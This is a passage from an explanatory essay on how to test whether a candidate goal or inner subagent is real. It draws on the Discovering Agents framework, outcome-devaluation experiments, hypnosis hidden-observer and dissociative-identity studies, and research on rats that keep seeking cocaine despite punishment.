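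Plasticity is 1/S, where S is the slope of a line relating path length to starting distance from the goal. If every extra metre of distance adds four metres to the path, S is 4 and plasticity is 0.25. An entity that always takes the shortest route has a plasticity of 1.

Someone can have high persistence but low plasticity, for example by zigzagging constantly while ending nearly every step slightly closer to the goal. Both measures assume that the observer has already named the goal and that the goal stays fixed. Lee and McShea say explicitly that the measures alone cannot identify a goal-directed system, and they offer no cut-off. When they applied the persistence measure to *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards a chemical that attracts them, persistence was only about 0.04 along most of the channel, although biologists commonly describe this behaviour as goal-directed.

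A more serious objection is that very simple things have both properties. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push and gets there from any point on the side. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring a system whose separate parts adjust to one another, as they do in a torpedo. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, accept the marble and call it minimally goal-directed. That is consistent, but passing the test then means much less, because a drive could pass without being anything most people would call an agent.

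Persistence and plasticity can also miss real goals, since, as Okasha observes, people often pursue a goal briefly and then change their minds or give up. Flexible behaviour also doesn't always come from planning. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they seem to study the terrain first. Experiments revealed that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision, which happens to produce a direct route. Okasha concludes that, in general, behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined. Considering hypothetical behaviour may help, but Okasha would rather look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. On that view, Anna's friends would need to look for such a state rather than keep extending their table.

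### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* defines agents by whether they adapt, not by whether they reach an end state. Roughly, an agent is something that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

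The paper's main example is a mouse that can step left or right on ice. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start to choose left. It will also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice changes so that it usually slips.

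A further intervention distinguishes what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. The experimenter makes the delivery of cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Anna's friends could do the same by making the balcony as loud as the living room and then moving a sofa in front of its door. If she no longer looks for another way round, the balcony was only a means of getting away from the noise.

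The agent must know about the change, or its failure to adapt proves nothing. In a post on agency and causation, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. If someone replaces the grass with a variety that needs less water, and he learns of this, he will probably water it less. If the change comes after he has settled on a policy and he can't revise it, we learn nothing about his goal. Similarly, if the host opens the back bedroom but tells nobody, smoking six cigarettes on the balcony is not evidence against the quiet-seeker.

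Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where the observer draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Similarly, Anna's habit might continue long after it stopped benefiting her, yet she would never have acquired it if going outside had brought no relief. The habit fails the criterion on its own but may pass when combined with the learning that produced it. An observer who wants a definite verdict must first decide whether the learning counts as part of the drive.

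The verdict also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the model leaves out what the agent really wants, the paper's procedure labels the nearest causes of it as the goal. An observer whose model of Anna included balconies and bedrooms but no measure of quiet would conclude that she wants to be in those places for their own sake.

The paper also applies the procedure to parts of a single system, which makes it especially relevant to subagents. In one common design for AI systems that learn from reward, a component called the actor chooses actions, and another called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. The procedure finds two agents, an actor that aims for a high score from the critic and a critic that aims for accurate estimates. If the model includes only the action, its result and the reward, the procedure finds one agent. The paper regards both the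 two-agent and one-agent descriptions as accurate.

The number of agents counted depends partly on an assumption. No experiment could show whether two unrelated sets of decisions belong to one agent or two, so to guarantee a correct answer, *Discovering Agents* assumes that they belong to two. If Anna's decisions about parties never interacted with her decisions about her pension, the procedure would count her as two agents. It can also count too few, because it merges two agents into one when they share a goal, as a person and a helpful robot might.

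### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists use a more practical test, called *outcome devaluation*, to tell a fixed goal from a fixed response. Bouton (2021) describes the standard version in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. In separate sessions, the experimenter pairs the pellets with an injection that makes the rat sick, so that it comes to reject them. Control rats receive the same pellets and injections on different days. Then all the rats can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive, so they can't learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant.

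If the rat presses less than the controls, it was pressing to get the pellets. This is *goal-directed action*, behaviour that depends on the current value of its outcome. If the rat presses as much as before, even though it would refuse a pellet, the pressing is a *habit*, behaviour that a cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

The two can look identical until someone runs the test. According to Lipton, Gonzales and Citri's *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* (2019), habits form when an animal is trained far more than it needs, or when rewards become available only after random intervals, so that pressing faster gains little. If the reward instead depends on the number of presses, animals press at a similar rate but remain sensitive to devaluation.

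Habits are more constant than goal-directed actions. An invariance test based on constant *behaviour* would therefore pass habits and fail goal-directed actions, when it should do the reverse.

Devaluation is consistent with the invariance test if pellets were only a means to the rat's goal, even though the rat counts as goal-directed because it can stop wanting them. A rat that wants palatable food keeps that goal throughout, and stops pressing when pellets no longer serve it. The verdict then depends on how generally the observer described the goal. A goal described as "pellets" fails the test and one described as "palatable food" passes, so the observer must choose the description before the test.

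Anna's gum evening was a devaluation of nicotine. She smoked as much as ever, so she was smoking either for some other reason or out of habit, and the back bedroom then ruled out a habit tied to the balcony. But nobody has devalued quiet. Her steady six withdrawals also fit a habit of leaving the living room every forty minutes for the nearest calm spot. To find out, her friends could have her spend the whole day before a party alone in a silent house. If she then leaves the crowd only once or twice, she was leaving for quiet. If she still leaves six times, habit becomes the better explanation, provided that the silent day satisfied her desire for quiet.

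That proviso causes trouble in real experiments. In several studies, people learned to press keys for two snacks, ate one of them until they were full, and then could press again. Many kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten, and two research teams concluded that they had formed habits, some after a single day of training. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still had goals. They might have wanted the food for later, or pressed because they were bored. Eating one snack might also have made the other less appealing, which would make the comparison less clear.

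Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money, and devalued one outcome by turning it from a gain into a loss. Most of the 107 students in their analysis adjusted their behaviour, whether they had trained for one day or three. Apparent habits were more common among students for whom the devaluation had been less effective and among those who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed the two earlier teams' data, and again found that habit-like behaviour depended on how well the devaluation had worked. A weak intervention can therefore let false goals pass the invariance test, or make people with real goals appear to act from habit in a devaluation test.

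Animal experiments can control for some of these problems. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to a flavoured drink before a test without rewards. On one day the drink was the flavour the mouse had earned by pressing a lever, and on another it was a different flavour. The mice drank similar amounts on both days, so fullness alone could not explain a difference in lever pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one.

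The result of even a well-run devaluation test applies only to the conditions of that test. Bouton reports that a habit weakens when the rat moves to a different box, and that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make the same lever-pressing goal-directed again.

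## The hidden observer in hypnosis and the identities in dissociative identity disorder

Anna's friends had to guess which inner agents she might contain, but some people report an inner agent themselves, and experimenters have tried to question it. Under hypnosis, a "hidden observer" may report pain that the hypnotised person denies feeling. In dissociative identity disorder (DID), formerly called multiple personality disorder, a person reports two or more identities, and one identity often claims no memory of what another did.

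### A hidden part that reports pain

The psychologist Ernest Hilgard and his colleagues studied the hidden observer at Stanford University in the 1970s. *The Dissociation of Consciousness* (Bitter, 2010) describes a typical experiment. The hypnotist suggested to a volunteer that an arm would feel no pain, then put the arm in ice-cold water. Most volunteers stayed relaxed and reported little or no pain. According to *Mechanisms of Hypnotic Pain Control* (Orne, 1976), Hilgard reached the hidden part by telling the volunteer that when he put his hand on their right shoulder, a part of them that was aware of everything would rate the pain itself. With his hand in place, the same person reported considerable pain.

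According to Bitter, 10 to 15% of people are highly hypnotisable and about 40% of those show the effect, so it occurs in roughly one person in twenty. William James reported a similar case in 1890, of a man who wrote automatically with a hand that had lost all feeling. When James pricked the hand hard, the man seemed not to notice, but the writing accused James of hurting it.

According to *Hilgard's Hidden Observer*, a University of Toronto dissertation, it is hard to pin down what Hilgard meant by the term, though in a 1973 essay he seems to have meant a second centre of consciousness. That alone would not make it a subagent, which also needs a goal. In Hilgard's procedure, the hidden part only gives ratings, and Orne notes that it does so without signs of suffering. If it wanted the pain to stop, one might expect it to pull the arm out of the water. James's case comes closer, since a complaint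 is at least an attempt to change something. Hilgard's experiments therefore test something more basic than whether a goal persists, which is whether the hidden reports have a source of their own that stays the same when the experimenter describes it differently.

### Changing what people expect

In his instruction, Hilgard told volunteers what the hidden part would be like. A high pain rating could come from a part that had registered the pain all along, or from a person giving the answer the instruction implied. Both explanations predicted the same ratings as long as the instruction stayed the same.

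In 1980, Nicholas Spanos and Erin Hewitt changed the instruction about the hidden observer. They led eight highly susceptible subjects to expect a hidden part that felt more pain, and eight others to expect one that felt less.

| | Told that the hidden part feels more | Told that the hidden part feels less |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if a hidden part registers the pain regardless | high hidden pain | high hidden pain |
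| Prediction if expectation determines the report | high hidden pain | low hidden pain |
| What subjects reported | high hidden pain | low hidden pain |

The experimenters applied the invariance test to framing by changing the description of the hidden part and looking for something that stayed the same. A part that monitored the pain independently should have given high ratings in both groups. The hidden part did not, so it fails the test, much as the nicotine-seeker did on Anna's gum evening. The connection between the suggestion and the report did hold in both groups. Spanos and Hewitt concluded that hidden reports come from people trying to play the role of a good hypnotic subject convincingly.

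Bitter resists this conclusion. Perhaps the second instruction did divide the subjects' awareness, but produced a hidden part that was even more numb than the rest of the person. Or perhaps the idea of a less aware observer made no sense to the subjects and they went along with it, as people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment gave wrong answers about the length of a line to agree with a group. Asch's participants could see the right answer, so conforming does not prove that someone lacks the information. But Asch's participants admitted afterwards that they had conformed, and Bitter acknowledges that Spanos and Hewitt's subjects did not.

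The psychologist John Kihlstrom describes a related risk in Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*. If a hypnotist pushes people too hard to expect an effect, they may behave as expected without having the experience. A low rating from the hidden part could then reflect obedience and be weak evidence of what the person had registered.

There is also evidence that hidden reports contain real information. Bitter cites work in which the reports accurately described the location, duration, intensity and quality of the pain, and an experiment in which the effect appeared in people who had not experienced the painful stimulus before the session. So under Hilgard's wording, the reports follow changes in the stimulus, but Spanos and Hewitt found that they also follow changes in the wording. In Woodward's terms, the relationship between stimulus and report is invariant under changes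 in the stimulus but not under changes in the wording.

### Are the subjects pretending?

Orne developed the *real-simulator design* to find out how much the experimental situation alone can explain. One experimenter selects people who do not respond to hypnosis and tells them to act as if they did. A hypnotist then treats these simulators the same way as the "reals", who are highly hypnotisable. If both groups behave alike, cues in the situation are enough to produce the behaviour, although the reals may still have experiences that the simulators lack. If they behave differently, the cues do not fully explain the behaviour.

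Bitter reports two such comparisons, one by Hilgard's group in 1978 and one by Nogrady and colleagues in 1983. They differed in how strongly the situation encouraged people to produce a hidden observer.

| Share reporting a hidden observer | Strong encouragement | Weak encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Reals | about 50% | about 40% |
| Simulators | about 75% | 0% |

The simulators produced hidden observers only when the situation called for them, while the reals changed much less. So the hidden observer changes with how experimenters describe it, but stays fairly stable when they change the pressure to have one. An experimenter who had tried only one of these changes of framing would have reached a different verdict.

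The reals also seem to be honest when they deny feeling pain. In a 1994 study that Bitter cites, researchers used skin conductance to detect deception. When asked for honest reports, 89% of reals met the criterion for truthfulness, compared with 35% of simulators. This is evidence that the pain relief is real, but only indirect evidence that the hidden part is.

Green, Page, Handley and Rasekhy combined the two approaches in 2005 by varying the wording in an experiment with reals and simulators. The hidden reports again depended on the wording, and Green and colleagues took this as evidence that the hidden observer is an artefact of the method. Kihlstrom and Barnier (2005) replied in *The hidden observer: A straw horse, undeservedly flogged*. They objected that Green and colleagues had screened their subjects inadequately and had departed from both Hilgard's technique and Orne's design. They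 also pointed out that reals and simulators responded very differently to the instruction that the hidden part would be less aware. This counts against the experiment's own conclusion, because the difference is hard to explain if both groups were simply following the same cues.

### Does dependence on framing show unreality?

Kihlstrom and Barnier's main objection, though, is conceptual. They argue that wording, and how people interpret it, influences everything that happens under hypnosis. Evidence that it also influences hidden reports therefore does not show that the hidden observer is an artefact, or that consciousness is undivided.

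Ordinary hypnotic pain relief supports them. In *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation* (2021), participants rated their pain at 46 on average after neutral suggestions, 56 after suggestions of more pain and 40 after suggestions of less. The changes were larger in more suggestible people. Hypnotic pain relief is real even though it depends on wording, so dependence on wording does not show that an effect is unreal. People have undergone major surgery with hypnosis as the only anaesthetic, and Orne mentions a woman who gave birth under hypnosis, moved to another city and went to great trouble to find another obstetrician who used it. She is unlikely to have done this if she had only been pretending the first time.

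I̶t is therefore a mistake to infer from wording-dependence alone that nothing real is there.

The comparison with pain relief also leaves the hidden observer's independence from the suggestion unsupported, and this independence is what the invariance test is meant to detect. Nobody claims that the relief existed before the hypnotist suggested it, but the hidden observer attracted attention because it seemed to have been registering the pain all along, whatever anyone had said about it. If the wording of the suggestion determines what the hidden observer reports, a person's awareness may really be divided while the suggestion lasts, but there is little reason to think the hidden part exists independently.

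The reply shows a general limit of testing by changing the framing. The "Fresh air" sign on Anna's balcony door probably didn't change her wish for quiet. But a hypnotic suggestion is meant to alter what the person experiences, so, like the wine at her party, it may change the thing being tested. If a hidden part changes when its description does, either no such part existed or the new description remade it, and we can't tell which from the reports alone. A milder version of this problem arises in Internal Family Systems when a therapist questions a part.

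How serious this problem is depends on how suggestible the person is and whether they take the wording as an instruction about what to feel. One could estimate the effect by measuring how much similar suggestions shift something else in the same person, such as an ordinary pain rating. If the hidden reports shifted no more than that, their dependence on wording would not be a special reason to doubt them.

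If a defender explains every change in the reports by saying that the suggestion remade the hidden part, no result could contradict the theory. The defender should therefore say in advance what a suggestion cannot change. Tataryn and Kihlstrom (2017) give an example of such a limit in *Hypnotic Tactile Anesthesia*, where they tested whether people could detect faint touches on the palm. Suggestions of numbness made people less sensitive, but suggestions of heightened touch had no significant effect. To test the hidden observer, an experimenter could deliver one of several patterns of shocks and ask the "less aware" part to identify it. A correct answer alongside a low pain rating would be evidence that the wording had changed the rating but left the information intact.

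Even that would not settle everything. Tataryn and Kihlstrom found no differences in behaviour between reals and simulators in any condition, but interviews afterwards suggested that the two groups' experiences had been very different. Bitter points out that accurate hidden reports could come from a single stream of attention that switches back and forth, rather than from two subjects who are conscious at the same time.

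### Identities that report amnesia for one another

Research on DID has done more to check reports against other measures. Some clinicians have taken the amnesia between identities literally, including Spiegel, Frischholz and Spira, who wrote in 1993 that it implies distinct memory stores that function independently. Two case studies seemed to fit this view. In one, a 31-year-old patient's main identity reported no memories of abuse, while a nine-year-old identity reported the abuse but nothing of the recent past. But a person may have a memory without reporting it.

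In *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012) tested for amnesia without relying on what people say they remember. Eleven patients each chose two identities, one that reported a traumatic past and one that reported no memory of it. Both identities answered questions about themselves, such as their favourite food or the name of their best friend. Two weeks later, the amnesic identity learned three target words, then saw a series of words on a screen and had 800 milliseconds to press "yes" for each target or "no" for any other word. Some of the "no" words were the amnesic identity's own answers, and some were the other identity's. People are slower to press "no" for a word they recognise as personal, so a delay reveals recognition.

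The analysis covered nine patients, 27 healthy women and 23 amateur actresses, each of whom had invented two identities and was trying to hide her knowledge of one from the other. For the healthy women, the "other identity" words were irrelevant words.

| Mean reaction time (milliseconds) | Irrelevant words | Other identity's words | Tested identity's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 461.5 | 487.4 | 491.1 |
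| Healthy women | 448.8 | 451.9 | 480.4 |
| Simulators | 470.7 | 496.5 | 525.1 |

The patients took about 26 milliseconds longer to respond to the other identity's words than to irrelevant ones, and about as long as they took for their own. If the amnesic identity had no access to the other's memories, its response times for the other identity's words and the irrelevant words should have matched, as they nearly did for the healthy women. The simulators were also 26 milliseconds slower, although the researchers had told them to avoid this.

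The result is less secure than the table suggests, because the study had only nine patients. Their delay for their own words, which was meant to show that the test worked, did not reach statistical significance. The result also does not refute every defender of inter-identity amnesia, since some hold that only conscious recollection is lost and that a memory can still influence behaviour. Huntjens and colleagues reply that patients should then have found the other identity's words somewhat familiar, but did not rate them as significantly more relevant to themselves than irrelevant words. But the ratings were 3.67 and 2.64 on a nine-point scale, and a real difference could easily fail to reach significance in a group this small. The experiment is better evidence against sealed memory stores than against a loss of conscious recollection.

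Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021) tested conscious memory more directly in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*. Huntjens also worked on this study, so the two studies are not fully independent. In one experiment, patients listened to a story about being at home or in a park, switched identity and listened to the other story. In another, each identity did a set of small tasks, such as colouring in shapes or filling cups with water. The patients then switched back to the first identity for the memory tests. The researchers compared them with actors simulating DID, people given only the first story and set of tasks, and people given both.

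When asked to recall freely, patients reported 8% of the other identity's story and 13% of its tasks, not significantly more than the simulators, who reported almost nothing. The groups differed when they were asked whether they recognised particular sentences as true of what had happened.

| Sentences recognised | First story | Second story | First tasks | Second tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 67% | 35% | 79% | 38% |
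| Simulators | 83% | 1% | 92% | 3% |
| People who received only the first | 86% | 2% | 89% | 10% |
| People who received both | 84% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

Patients recognised about half as much of the other identity's material as of their own. Guessing does not explain this, because they wrongly accepted very few sentences about things that had not happened. Simple pretence doesn't explain it well either. The actors, who could win a prize, denied almost everything, as people feigning amnesia usually would. The patients' recognition fell between that of people who had never encountered the material and that of people who remembered it normally.

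Marsh and colleagues favour the explanation that the amnesia is partly a mistaken belief about memory. An identity that believes it cannot reach another's memories may not search for them, or may not accept them as its own when they come to mind. This would explain the gap between free recall, which requires a search, and recognition, which supplies the answer. The study did not test the theory's further prediction that stronger beliefs of this kind go with worse free recall but not with worse performance on indirect tests. The samples were also small, with only 12 patients remaining in the story experiment and 14 in the tasks. These patients remembered less of their own material than the comparison groups did, so part of their difficulty may be unrelated to identities.

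### Separate memories and separate goals

These experiments are evidence against separate memory stores, but not directly against separate goals. Two people who share a diary can want different things. If Anna contained both a nicotine-seeker and a quiet-seeker, both would presumably know where the balcony is, and that shared knowledge wouldn't make either less of an agent. Complete amnesia wouldn't establish separate goals either, since someone who forgets last night's party may want the same things this morning.

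An earlier experiment that Huntjens and colleagues describe bears more directly on goals. Patients in one identity learned to associate neutral words with something pleasant or unpleasant. After they switched, the words kept these associations, even though the new identity reported no memory of the learning. At least some newly learned likes and dislikes therefore pass between identities. A word's emotional tone is very different from a lasting goal, but this transfer would be surprising if identities valued things entirely separately.

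To test an identity for invariance, an experimenter would need a goal that one identity has and another lacks. Suppose one wants to visit a sister and the other wants to avoid her. The experimenter could make the visit easier or harder, describe it as a family duty or a day out, and offer another way to see the sister when the first fails. If each identity kept its own goal and found new ways to pursue it, that would be evidence for two subagents, even if both remembered every previous visit. If both changed their minds whenever a therapist described the identities differently, their goals would depend on framing, as the hidden observer's reports do.

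The existing samples are poorly suited to such a test because both studies included only patients who could switch identities on request. Marsh and colleagues recruited 19 patients for the story experiment and excluded three who could not switch and three in whom a third identity interfered. An identity that stays when asked to leave, or intrudes unasked, is a better candidate for a subagent with its own goal than one that comes and goes on request.

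## Rats that keep seeking cocaine when it is punished

A rat cannot understand a hypnotist's wording, so experiments on rats avoid the problem that a new description may change the thing being tested. Researchers instead change the rats' incentives and circumstances, more harshly than anyone could with Anna. They have let rats take cocaine for weeks or months, then shocked them for seeking it or offered them something else. The candidate goal is cocaine, and the invariance test is whether the rats keep pursuing it.

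### Shock after a long history of cocaine

In these experiments, a rat presses a lever to receive a dose of cocaine through a fine tube in its vein. *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat* (2004) introduced three tests modelled on the diagnostic criteria for addiction. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* (Everitt, 2014) describes a rat as meeting all three criteria if it keeps trying to get cocaine when a signal shows that none is available, works unusually hard for a dose, and continues despite mild shocks to its feet. About a fifth of rats met all three after 100 days of taking cocaine, but not after 40.

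That fraction depends partly on how researchers set the cut-offs. In a brain-imaging experiment, *Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, a rat met a criterion if it scored above the group's 60th percentile, so about 40% of rats had to meet each criterion, however mild their behaviour. If the three scores were unrelated, 0.4³ or about 6% of rats would meet all three, and if the scores ranked the rats identically, 40% would. In that experiment, 8 of 43 rats (19%) met all three. In *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*, 5 of 45 (11%) did.

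Everitt also describes a task that separates seeking the drug from taking it. The rat's first press on a seeking lever starts a random wait of about two minutes. The first press after the wait brings out a second lever, and one press on that lever delivers cocaine. Once the rat has learned this, the experimenters make half the cycles end in a shock, with no second lever and no cocaine. The rat can't predict which ones. All the rats with a brief history of taking cocaine stopped seeking it, but about 20% of those with a long history continued, whether or not their intake had been rising.

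In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory threatened rats with shock instead of punishing them, by presenting a signal they had learned to associate with shock. The signal suppressed seeking far less in rats with a long history of cocaine than in rats with a brief one, and this was true of all the long-history rats, not just a fifth of them. So even switching from threatened to actual shock changes how many rats pass.

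Jones, Belin-Rauscent and colleagues (2023), in *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits*, studied longer periods of seeking. Their 39 male rats had to seek cocaine for 15 minutes at a time before receiving any, and a cue that had accompanied earlier doses sustained their seeking. After 20 daily sessions, the experimenters punished seeking in five more. *Incentive Cocaine-Seeking Habits and Their Compulsive Manifestation* (Fouyssac, Hynes and colleagues, 2025), which later used the same procedure, reports that every sixteenth press in the last seven minutes of each 15-minute period brought a one-second shock of 0.45 milliamps.

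A clustering algorithm sorted the 39 rats by how many shocks they accepted, classing 18% as highly compulsive, 41% as intermediate and 41% as low. The highly compulsive rats kept earning the maximum number of doses, while the others took less and less. The groups showed no difference in pain sensitivity on a hot-plate test. Such an algorithm will divide almost any group, but Jones, Belin-Rauscent and colleagues report a real gap between the highly compulsive rats and the rest, and the pattern recurred in a second group of animals.

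If the set of interventions includes only an ordinary session and a punished one, the drive to seek cocaine passes the invariance test in about one in five rats with a long history of taking the drug. The other rats may have no such drive, or they may want cocaine less than they want to avoid a shock.

### Offering something else

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats a choice between two levers, with no shock. One lever delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day a rat tried each lever twice and then chose between them eight times, at ten-minute intervals. Choosing one reward meant forgoing the other on that trial. Almost all the rats (94%) preferred saccharin.

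The preference persisted despite a sixfold increase in the dose of cocaine, to half the amount that causes convulsions. It also persisted when the saccharin was delayed by up to 18 seconds, and when a reward took eight presses instead of two.

Most of these rats had never had cocaine before, but two groups had. The first, of 24 rats, had learned to prefer the cocaine lever while the other lever gave nothing. When the other lever began to give saccharin, most of them soon switched, and after ten days only two still preferred cocaine. The second group, of 11 rats, had been given access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and none of them preferred it, even though their daily intake had risen from about 7 mg to 26 mg during that time.

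Social contact can have the same effect as sweetness. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes the standard procedure, in which two rats share a cage and one then learns to respond for access to the other. Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, let rats choose between a companion and either heroin or methamphetamine. The rats consistently chose the companion, regardless of the drug, the dose or their sex. Delaying or punishing access to the companion weakened this preference. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a 2021 experiment by Venniro's group that found a similar result for cocaine.

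The result does not extend to every drug. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022) offered Wistar rats either alcohol or a short time with a cagemate, and 28 of 32 preferred alcohol. A second group, offered time with unfamiliar partners instead, chose alcohol about 96% of the time. Long isolation made rats work harder for company but did not change this choice. Females kept choosing alcohol even when it took 10 times as much effort as company, and males did so even at 16 times the effort.

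Yet the same laboratory had earlier found that only about 15% of Wistar rats choose alcohol over saccharin. A drive to seek alcohol therefore passes the test in nearly every rat when the alternative is company, but fails in about 85% of them when it is saccharin. The drug and the strain are the same, so the results differ mainly because the alternatives do.

In *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, Nowak, Estes and colleagues (2025) had rats choose between cocaine and a sucrose pellet. Cocaine always took three presses, while the number of presses needed for a pellet rose from one to 50 over 21 trials. Rats tended to choose sucrose in the early trials and cocaine in the later ones, and their choices also depended on the dose of cocaine. When each choice of cocaine set off a loud, unpleasant noise, males chose sucrose more often but females did not.

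### Losing a choice and losing a goal

A rat that chooses saccharin over cocaine may still want cocaine. When Lenoir and colleagues offered plain water instead of saccharin, the rats preferred cocaine. The same ambiguity arose when Anna's host made everyone who left the living room wash up.

A choice between two rewards shows which one the rat ranks higher. Choosing saccharin over cocaine rules out the candidate goal only if that goal is "cocaine before anything else". A rat that always ranked saccharin above cocaine and cocaine above water would make the same choice as most of these rats without its goals ever changing. To test this account, an experimenter would have to state the ranking before seeing the choices.

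Company can also reduce drug seeking when the drug is no longer available. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained male rats to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine or heroin. They then stopped supplying the drug and, four weeks later, tested whether the cue that used to accompany it would make the rats poke again. Rats that had just spent 30 minutes with two young rats poked less than rats that had been alone. Toy rats and anaesthetised rats did not have this effect.

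The companions had gone by the time of the test, so their visit must have changed something in the rat, not just its options, as the wine may have changed Anna's wish for quiet. Zheng and colleagues looked for that change among dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region important for reward. Drug seeking normally increased the activity of these cells, but the increase was smaller after the rats had had company.

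Of 380 cells the researchers followed, 22% responded only during cocaine seeking, 17% only during contact with another rat, and 9% during both. That overlap is close to what chance would produce if the two responses were unrelated, since 31% of the cells responded to cocaine seeking and 26% to contact, which gives an expected overlap of about 8%. Stronger evidence of separate groups is that cells that responded more to one tended to respond less to the other, and that each group inhibited the other. Activating a pathway that mainly supplies the social group also reduced drug seeking, much as company did.

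Drug seeking may therefore have a partly separate cause in the brain, as the causal sense of "real" requires. But a separate group of cells need not have a goal, and could equally well produce a fixed response to a cue.

### Has anyone tried both changes on the same rats?

The shock experiments and the choice experiments involve partly different rats, which may explain their seemingly opposite results. The rats that persist under shock are a minority with a long history of taking cocaine, whereas most of the rats that chose saccharin had taken very little cocaine.

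The 11 rats with a long history are a fairer comparison, but there are too few to settle the matter. If a fifth of such rats would choose cocaine over saccharin, the chance that a group of 11 would include none of them is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%. So the punishment-resistant fifth may be an exception to the preference for saccharin that this experiment missed.

A direct test would first identify the rats that keep seeking cocaine when it is punished, then give them a choice between cocaine and something else. None of these experiments does that, though two come close.

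Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, punished 105 rats for seeking cocaine and let 68 of them earn sucrose at the same time. Among rats with a long history, sucrose made it easier for most to give up cocaine. But a minority persisted, and sucrose did not reduce its size. These rats had not lost interest in other rewards, because they worked for sucrose as much as the rest did. They did not have to give up cocaine to get it, however, so the experiment does not reveal which they would have chosen. (The earlier experiments in which a fifth of the rats persisted also provided an alternative reward.)

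Venniro and colleagues did impose an exclusive choice, between a drug and a companion. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse, where Venniro worked, reports that the researchers first measured how hard each rat would work for the drug and whether it would continue despite shocks (NIDA, 2018). The rats differed on these measures, but they always chose the companion. *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* likewise reports that the effect did not depend on a rat's addiction score.

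This is the best evidence that a drive can persist despite shock and still give way to an alternative. But the drugs were heroin and methamphetamine, and the alcohol results are a reason not to assume that findings for one drug apply to another. None of these experiments tested the same punishment-resistant rats with both shock and an exclusive choice when the drug was cocaine.

### Does a goal persist, or only a response?

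A rat that resists punishment might accept shocks because it wants cocaine very much, or because the sight of the lever triggers pressing regardless of what follows. In *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, Jones, Paladino and colleagues (2023) used outcome devaluation to distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers devalued cocaine by infusing each rat beforehand with enough to roughly match the level it usually maintained for itself. For the next ten minutes, the rat could press the seeking lever but received no more cocaine. The researchers compared how much it pressed with how much it pressed on a day without the infusion.

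The researchers ran this test on 54 rats, before and after four days in which a third of trials included a shock. They counted a rat as resistant if it still completed at least 65% of its usual number of trials on the fourth day. On average, the groups behaved as follows:

| | Before punishment | After punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Males that gave way to shock | habit | goal-directed |
| Males that resisted | habit | habit |
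| Females that gave way to shock | goal-directed | goal-directed |
| Females that resisted | habit | habit |

Many of the males that pressed less when punished seem to have switched from habit to pursuing a goal once the shocks began. The resistant rats did not switch and, on average, kept pressing both when it brought shocks and when they had already had plenty of cocaine. If they had been pursuing a constant goal of getting cocaine, they should have pressed less after the infusion. Their constant behaviour may therefore reflect a persistent response rather than a goal.

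Resistance was modestly associated with habitual pressing after punishment, with a correlation of 0.35 in males, just short of statistical significance, and 0.43 in females. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share 12% of their variation in males and 18% in females. Habitual pressing before punishment did not predict resistance, so it is not clear that habit caused the resistance. Some of the resistant rats pressed less after the infusion, which suggests that they were pursuing cocaine rather than pressing out of habit.

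Everitt points out a problem with the method. Cocaine is a stimulant, so a rat that has just received some may keep pressing because it is more active, even if it wants no more. Jones, Paladino and colleagues respond by citing their earlier work, in which they damaged either a brain region needed for habits or one needed for goal-directed action. In each case, the result of their satiety test changed in the expected direction. A test that measured only general activity would probably not have distinguished the two so clearly.

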